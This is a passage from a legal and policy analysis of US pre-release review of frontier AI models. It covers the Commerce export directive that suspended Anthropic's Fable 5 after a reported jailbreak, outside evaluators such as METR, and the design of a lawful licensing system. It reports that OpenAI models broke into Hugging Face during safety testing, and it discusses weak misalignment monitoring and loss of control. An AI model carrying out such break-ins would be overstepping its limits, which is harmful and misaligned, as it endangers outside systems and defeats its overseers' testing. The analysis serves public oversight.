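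The other 28 records are messages in which the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may have a model early. It says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists it received, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. The first message is dated 25 June, a day before OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials were therefore selecting partners five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so.

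Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The leaks settle the first question only partly, because a developer cannot tell from them whether its next model counts as "state-of-the-art". The last question matters most to the United Kingdom, whose institute tests American models. When Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) raised the possibility that foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond.

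### Should the rules be secret?

There is a good case for classifying the benchmark. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign hackers might also learn from the questions which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous, or even how to carry them out. Officials have cited national security as a reason to keep the framework secret too, and added that it is still changing.

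These reasons are weaker for the framework than for the benchmark. A company could not cheat on a test just by knowing how long the review lasts or how the government selects partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The government's legal position is also awkward, because the government claims an exemption for classified national security information. Yet in August a White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that officials don't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

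Secrecy can also undermine a voluntary scheme. Companies not invited to the briefing may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

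Favouritism is another worry. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the Democrats, or that holds up one company's model while approving a rival's. The think tank opposes Trump and offers no evidence that either has happened, but if either did, probably nobody outside the process would find out. The concern extends beyond Trump's opponents. More than two dozen groups, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, have asked for the framework to be published.

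The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. As a compromise, it proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, while the benchmark would stay classified. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, funds many of them.

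### The testers that companies invite

Developers have recently given private evaluators more access than any published government agreement provides. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, would have access similar to its staff's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

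The following month, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as "embedded assessors". According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. The assessor could presumably refuse to delay, but it has a reason to agree if it hopes to be invited back.

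Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. AI companies can limit their evaluators' access or do without them, as the Associated Press pointed out.

METR nevertheless criticised its host in a review published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also came to think the company monitored its models less well than the public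 evidence suggested. An evaluator who could only send questions to the finished model would not have learned this.

Government testers have other advantages. The NSA knows of software flaws and foreign hacking methods that it cannot share with a non-profit group, and it can test a model against copies of classified systems. Government scientists with security clearances can check whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct, which private testers often cannot lawfully do. An agency that receives models from several competitors can also compare them before release. But Executive Order 14409 offers the government access to a model and does not mention access to the developer's staff, training records or internal monitoring. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face questions about these anyway.

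### Are 30 days and the present staff enough?

Officials may take less than the 30-day maximum. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, and the government approved a broad release within 12 days, by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. However, OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the preview.

A month is probably enough to run a fixed set of hacking problems, which a computer can mark automatically. It is much less adequate for testing AI agents, which take many steps on their own, because someone has to examine all the steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way.

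Testers can have a lot of activity to review. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face carried out 17,600 hacking actions in about five days, according to Hugging Face's analysis. One person reading an action a minute would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Testers can split the reading, which takes more staff, or give much of it to another AI system, which they then have to trust.

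CAISI is too small to test every major model from five developers. The NSA has far more people, but it does not disclose how many test AI. A longer review would also delay useful models for the hospitals and utilities that the order is meant to protect. The government could reduce the pressure on pre-release review by starting tests while a model is still in training and continuing them after release. The 2024 agreements allowed for tests after release, but the order's procedure ends before release.

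### Biological risk and loss of control

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber capability, and the order does not mention biology. A model that could guide a terrorist through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The unpublished framework's reference to "national security risks" might be broad enough to include such a model, though nothing in the leaks confirms this. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* concludes from the leaks that the framework seems to leave out many core safety concerns.

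Testing for biological risk depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements and the developers' own tests. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, had told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results, including results on biological weapons and on a model's ability to copy itself. The hacking benchmark is a poor substitute for a biological one, because testers can safely let a model attack a practice network but cannot let it help a volunteer make a dangerous pathogen. For biological tests, they have to use harmless organisms or written questions and then judge how far the results apply to a real weapon.

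The government covers loss of control even less. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, calls for national security agencies' AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", but this applies only to systems the government itself uses. METR and the other invited evaluators do most of the outside work on loss of control. The administration has not said how it will check the companies' promises in the September accord.

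A review just before release would also come too late for some of these dangers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own safety testing, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar breaches, as Nolan reported. To prevent them, an outside tester would have to inspect the developer's test environment before the developer switched the model on.

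## Can existing law be used to block or withdraw a model?

No federal statute expressly lets an agency stop a developer from releasing an AI model to the American public. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew the models in response. The order's legality depends largely on whether a chatbot's answer to a foreigner's question counts as an export.

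### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and released Fable 5, a version of the model with added safeguards, to the public.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

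The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Gizmodo mentions an earlier worry that entities connected to China had gained access to Mythos.

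Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said that outside testers, including the US government, had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

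Both accounts could be true, because a method demonstrated on trivial flaws may also work on serious ones. Testers could have found out by trying it on harder targets. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce acted before the government could have set up the testing process in Executive Order 14409.

Some observers suspected another motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. The administration's allies denied that the directive was connected to the dispute.

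Commerce relaxed the directive in stages. On 26 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

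### OpenAI's limited release

Also on 26 June, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The government had requested this restriction but published no order. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards a wider one, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The risk-analysis firm RANE reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI had released the model more widely by 8 July.

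OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that did. An adviser who works with major laboratories said the industry was "walking on eggshells", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the government had created an almost complete moratorium on new releases. This was an overstatement, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were widely available within two weeks. His complaint about an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" is better supported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's announcement, argued that the administration itself did not know what safety standards would satisfy it.

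At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States would hurt its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, National Law Review reports.

### The powers Commerce cited

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send such a letter without publishing it or asking for comments, and the requirement applies at once. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited in the letter.

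One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the EAR's military-intelligence rule. It lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, even if the item is on no control list, when there is an unacceptable risk that it will help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mythos 5's hacking skills make that risk plausible. But Commerce barred foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence use it feared. Commerce could answer that a Chinese agency would hide behind an account in Canada or France, much as Chinese companies allegedly use resellers for distillation. That would justify strict checks on foreign customers more easily than a ban on all of them. Mondaq calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented on these grounds.

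Commerce also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The provision fits Commerce's method well, because Congress named a notice to a single company as an example of such a control. However, it covers technologies that several departments have identified together through a process that includes public notice and comment. Nothing about the Anthropic case appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish such notices. Commerce might rely on a 2018 request for comments that listed AI among possible emerging technologies, but that request concerned broad fields of research rather than particular products.

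Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. Commerce therefore also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

### When does using a model become an export?

The EAR also cover some transfers within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. This does not apply if the engineer is an American citizen or permanent resident. A deemed export requires a "release", meaning the foreign person actually learns the technology or sees the source code (the instructions that programmers write).

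| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A developer sends a model's weights to a server in Germany | Yes, if the export rules cover the weights |
| A foreign employee in California works directly with the weights | Probably a deemed export, if the weights are controlled technology |
| A foreign employee in California receives a program only as object code, the version a computer runs | No |
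| A customer in Germany sends a prompt and receives an ordinary answer | No, under BIS's long-standing advice |
| The answer contains controlled technical information | Arguably yes, for that answer |

Most people who used Fable 5 fall in the fourth row. They sent text over the internet and received text back, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. Its opinions on cloud services, the first from 2009, treat remote use of software in much the same way, and they were still on its website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

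Commerce could respond that if a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's replies, a technique called distillation, then access to the replies may amount to access to the technology behind them. But the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with a great deal of effort, use it to reconstruct something like the source code. Harvard Law Review concludes that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release.

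The analogy is good but incomplete, because the object-code exclusion applies only to people inside the United States. Sending a program abroad is an export even in object code. The analogy therefore helps Anthropic most with foreign users in the United States. For users abroad, the company's main defence is that the program never leaves its servers.

### The best argument for Commerce

Commerce's legal authority is strongest over the weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them "the actual technology item itself". A control on weights could apply to foreign employees who work with them, though it might also shut out some researchers needed to repair the safeguards. It would not apply to customers, because they never receive the weights.

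Rozenshtein considers whether the rules could apply to customers through the model's outputs. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item that the rules cover, and they cover some hacking software. If a user in another country asks Fable for help with a program that breaks into computers, and Fable supplies a working method, the reply itself might be controlled technology. It would clearly count as released, because the user receives it.

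This theory fits dangerous answers better than it fits the directive. Commerce named the models, not a category of answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. BIS has also said that "potential access" is not a release, and answers that do not yet exist are only potential access. The rules on hacking technology exempt some information that people share to report and repair vulnerabilities, and this exemption may cover the kind of output Anthropic described.

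Rozenshtein notes that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The strength of that defense depends on the facts about the jailbreak. A short suspension of Fable would be easier to justify if the jailbreak gave users access to serious hacking skills. But if it exposed only what other public models already offered, Commerce would have no good reason under this theory to stop a foreign student from using Fable to translate a poem.

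Even if the export-law theory is sound, it would not give the government a general power to withdraw models. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners in 90 minutes, not because export law forbade them to use it. A developer that verified its customers' nationality in advance could comply with the same letter and keep serving Americans, including criminals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that the order would do so. An official quoted by Axios gave this reading some support, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

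Commerce could strengthen its position by adding models to the control list. Mondaq suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, which BIS can use for items that it has not yet classified. Developers would then at least know which technical features made a model subject to control. But in November BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

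A listing would also not solve the problem of remote use. The reasoning behind the November rule on foreign data centres is hard to apply to a model on a server in Virginia, because no chip or program goes abroad. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over remote use, but only of items that the export rules already control.

### Emergency powers and supply-chain rules

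The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury enforces many of the resulting sanctions, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. A similar order could bar Anthropic from serving particular foreign companies or countries, and the Treasury would not have to prove that a chatbot's answer is an export. The Act would be a poor tool for keeping a model from Americans, because a purely domestic sale involves no foreign interest.

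The Act also has an exception that export-control law lacks. Under the Berman Amendment, a president cannot use the Act to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Congress wrote the exception broadly, to cover information in any format. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of it. A chatbot's answers seem at least as informational as TikTok's videos, although the government could argue that working attack code is a tool rather than a publication.

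Another possible basis is Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which Trump issued under the same Act. It lets Commerce prohibit deals in information technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls. Commerce used the resulting rules in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. It could try to do the same with a Chinese chatbot. But the order was meant to address dangerous technology entering the United States, so it is a weak basis for restricting the export of an American model.

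### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force it to remove safeguards from Claude. The Act is better suited to that kind of demand than to ordering a company to withdraw a model, because this power is mainly meant for obtaining goods and services.

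The president can also use the Act to allocate materials, services and facilities. An aggressive lawyer might argue that this includes reserving a new model for defence work. But to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. A developer can copy a model in minutes, so the model is hardly scarce. The chips that run it may be scarce, and the president could more plausibly claim some of their capacity for the armed forces, which might slow a release without forbidding it.

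Joe Biden's 2023 order used a different part of the Act, the power to collect information about industry, to demand safety test results from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies also had to report their plans and how they protected the models' weights. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power for surveys of industrial capacity, not for continuing supervision of one technology. No court had settled the point when Trump revoked the order.

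A future president could require the reports again. Officials would then learn about a dangerous model before its release, which under Executive Order 14409 happens only if the developer agrees. But the developer could still release the model after reporting it, so the government would need another power to stop the release. Most of the Act's powers are also temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing them.

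### Pressure through government contracts

A government that cannot forbid a release can still refuse to buy from the developer. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic tested the limits of this power. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

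The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court. A federal judge in California permanently blocked the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 on 27 August, together with Hegseth's ban on contractors. The judge found that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights and administrative procedure law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026).

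The rulings leave the government with the weaker part of its threat, the loss of a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report that by May 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $47 billion a year, over 200 times as much. The California judge blocked the part that would have hurt the company far more, a ban on business with every military contractor. Some contractors stopped using Claude while they waited for the outcome, so an unlawful order can do damage before a court stops it.

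Agencies can also write conditions into contracts, such as requiring a developer to submit new models for testing. The contract terms the government proposed in 2026 were instead meant to let it use the AI it buys without the developer's restrictions. A testing condition could bind a company that wants government work, but another developer could turn down the contract and release its model without submitting it for testing.

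### The lawsuit and the threat to do it again

Anthropic did not challenge the June directive in court, and later told Bloomberg that it was "grateful to the administration". But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the directive and stop the government from enforcing it. Legion is an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under both export-control law and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

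No ruling had been publicly reported by early December. The government can argue that the case became moot when Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed it. Courts sometimes hear such a case anyway if the dispute ends too quickly for a normal lawsuit to resolve it and the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. Legion would also have to get past Congress's limits on suits over export controls, perhaps by arguing that Commerce had no authority at all. Until a court rules, Commerce can send another letter on the same legal theory.

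Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has given Legion some evidence that existing law could be used to block or withdraw a model. In an October interview, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model, and promised that the administration would act urgently if another "real issue" arose.

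Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent. Those limits covered programs that a buyer could take away and run, so they are a better precedent for model weights than for a chatbot. His remarks may also help a company that sues over export controls. Congress passed the export-control law to protect national security and foreign policy, and the company could use his remarks to argue that officials were instead punishing it for failing to cooperate.

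Michael thinks existing laws are more than sufficient for AI laboratories, based on a personal reading and on comments from Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. On 4 November, Michael said that "in the next week or two" the task force would list all the laws and regulations that apply to the laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Michael said the list was meant to reassure the public, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a rule that killed the industry.

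The list does not seem to have appeared by early December. The White House's account of the task force's meeting with AI companies on 3 December covered deadlines under the September accord and the security of encryption, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced guidance the same day on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over their AI systems. Prosecutors weigh such controls when they decide how to treat a company suspected of breaking the law. The guidance creates no new offence and gives the department no power to approve a model before release.

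## What would a lawful licensing system need?

A licensing system for AI would require developers to get a government agency's approval before releasing certain models. Congress could create such a system, but it would have to explicitly give an agency the power to license models, and the agency would have to respect free speech and administrative law when using that power. A president who tried to build one from existing statutes would probably lose in court.

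### Why Congress would have to act

Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read a vague statute as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency could set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and had used this power to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to hold that such a large change to the energy market needed clear authorisation from Congress.

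*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that AI licensing would undoubtedly raise a major question too. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and no agency has specific authority over what models can do.

Agencies have also lost an advantage in court. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves whether a statute gives an agency the power it claims.

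The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that if Congress clearly left a policy choice to an agency, courts still ask only whether the agency acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring an important part of the problem. A licensing statute should therefore explicitly let the agency decide which capabilities require a licence, and name the harms that should guide its decision. If Congress wrote only "dangerous models", judges would decide what that meant.

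The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs makes existing law look even less promising. Trump had based the tariffs on a power to "regulate" imports in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that a power to regulate imports does not include the separate power to tax them. By similar reasoning, a power to control exports does not include a power to license releases to Americans.

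Three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, added that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three saw no need for the doctrine, and the dissenters thought it should not apply to foreign affairs. So no majority has decided whether a president could avoid the doctrine by presenting AI licensing as an emergency measure against China. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) predicts that the doctrine will matter less in future, partly because Barrett now treats it as ordinary interpretation. That change would not help a president much, because ordinary interpretation was enough to defeat the tariffs.

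Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applies a test from Gorsuch's opinion, which is whether the president would have any constitutional power left if the statute failed. The president had none over tariffs. He may have some over military technology, because he commands the armed forces, but he has little over civilian technology. A general-purpose chatbot is mostly civilian. Del Terzo also points out that after courts blocked Trump's emergency order against TikTok, Congress passed a specific law in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

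### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. How it affects a licensing law depends partly on whether the law restricts a model's code, weights or outputs.

Code has the best claim to protection. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. Courts sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The decision never became binding nationwide, but Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms for the same reason.

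Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights express nothing because no human writes or can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, similarly regards them as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare essay counters that language models are models of expression and so a form of "pure speech".

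The law professor Salib argues that a chatbot's answers are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. Courts would still review limits on the answers, but less strictly, as they do with limits on loudspeakers. Mark and Scher think courts would protect text a person produces with a model, because the model amplifies that person's own speech.

The answer determines how much the government has to prove.

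| How a court sees the restriction | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| It targets what software does, whatever the software expresses | An important interest, and a rule that limits little more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
| It targets particular content | A compelling interest, and a rule that fits it closely (strict scrutiny) |
| It bans the publication of particular information | "Direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm |

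A licensing agency could face both kinds of scrutiny. A test in which a model attacks a practice network measures what the model does, while a test of whether it will write instructions for making a virus looks more like a rule about content. Governments rarely pass strict scrutiny, but Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. A limit on bioweapon instructions should be easier to defend than that ban. Limits meant to prevent loss of control would be harder to defend, because the government has less evidence of how it would happen.

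A licensing agency could lose in court even under the more lenient test. The Lawfare essay on safety laws gives the example of an agency that deliberately sets standards so high that no model can pass. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that the First Amendment is also an obstacle to rules on the documents in which developers set out a model's values. A licence condition about weapons is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than one about a model's opinions.

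### The safeguards for a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that an outright ban on publication is unconstitutional, but they accept some licensing systems, because a speaker who meets the conditions can get permission. The leading case, Freedman v. Maryland (1965), concerned a cinema owner who had to show films to state censors before screening them.

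Mark and Scher list four safeguards from this line of cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. Without clear standards, an official could reject a developer for its politics and cite safety as the reason, and without a deadline, the official could get the same result by never replying. Courts require fewer safeguards if a licensing system ignores content, though officials still need definite standards.

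Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible, since Congress cannot know how judges will rule. A developer may also have a right to fair treatment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of *Governing AI R&D*, advises the government to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. From then on, officials would generally have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond before taking that interest away.

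### Could the government classify AI research?

Licensing controls finished models, but a rival could still learn how to build one from a published paper. Mark and Scher therefore consider a system like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", even if a private scientist works it out without government help. A similar law for AI would let an agency define sensitive areas of research, where researchers could not publish their work until the agency declassified it.

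Secrecy can slow an enemy. In 1940 American physicists, urged by Leo Szilard, withheld a finding that graphite worked well in nuclear reactors. German scientists got their own measurement of graphite wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it.

The constitutional objection to classification is that it would ban publication itself, and academic research is strongly protected speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979, a federal judge barred The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

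That judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The harm from a more efficient training method is less certain, because the method might help a hospital as easily as a terrorist, and any harm would depend on what many other people did with it. Mark and Scher doubt that such a speculative danger would meet the test. The government would have a stronger case for suppressing a working attack on a power grid than for suppressing a general algorithm.

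Enforcement would also be difficult because an AI researcher can email a method to someone who already has the chips to use it, whereas a bomb-maker who learns the physics still needs uranium or plutonium. The government can more easily classify research that it funds or carries out itself, because the researchers agree to secrecy when they take the job.

### Can rules keep up with models?

A licensing agency would also have to write detailed rules under its statute. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments.

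If an agency had sent a draft to the White House on 26 June 2026, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, the agency might have finished in late February 2027. OpenAI had already reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. Progress may also be getting faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

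The Paperwork Reduction Act can add delay if an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions. The steps Mark and Scher list take 208 days, and a 60-day review follows. A system that covered only a few frontier developers might avoid this delay.

Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts interpret the exception narrowly. After the September 11 attacks, courts accepted it for rules that kept people who posed security risks from holding pilot's licences. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a judge rejected it for the mask mandate on public transport. Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions into the licensing statute. Congress could limit them to technical tests, which need frequent updates, and keep the full procedure for deadlines, appeals and the grounds for refusal. Outsiders could still catch mistakes in these slower-changing rules.

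Informal control is faster, but developers lose much of their protection. A developer can challenge a written refusal in court, but if it is pressured by phone, it has little evidence to show a judge. In spring 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied although it was unclear whether the law required it to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, argues that such decisions stop companies from planning, favour insiders and make corruption easier. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises Executive Order 14409 for bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

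### A 30-day review, worked through

Suppose Congress required a 30-day review of any model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The developer submits the model and its own test results. Government testers have 20 days to examine it and then show the developer what they found. By day 30, the agency must grant a licence or refuse in writing. To keep blocking the release after a refusal, the agency must go to court within a week and prove that the model is dangerous and its safeguards inadequate.

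| Legal requirement | How the design meets it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | The statute names the agency, the two dangers and the power to refuse | It does not cover other dangers, such as loss of control |
| Clear standards | The agency publishes its criteria but keeps the test questions secret | Experts may disagree about what counts as significant help |
| Prompt decision | The developer may release the model if the agency has not replied by day 30 | A short-staffed agency might miss a danger, or refuse just to gain time |
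| Access to a court | A judge and lawyers with security clearances can see the secret evidence | The court needs technical advice, and the case takes time |
| Burden on the government | The agency must prove its case | Proof is difficult if nobody can safely run the most realistic test |

This design would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. The unpublished framework for Executive Order 14409 would do much worse if Congress simply made it compulsory, because judges would have trouble telling whether officials had followed it.

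Open-weight models would be the hardest cases. If the agency refused a closed model, the developer could improve its safeguards and apply again. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a refusal might amount to a permanent ban on publishing the weights. The agency could reply that the developer may still offer the model through its own servers. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

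Congress could also require a review before a developer uses a model internally, for example to automate its own research. The developer would then have a weaker free-speech argument, because it would not be publishing anything.

### What should trigger the review?

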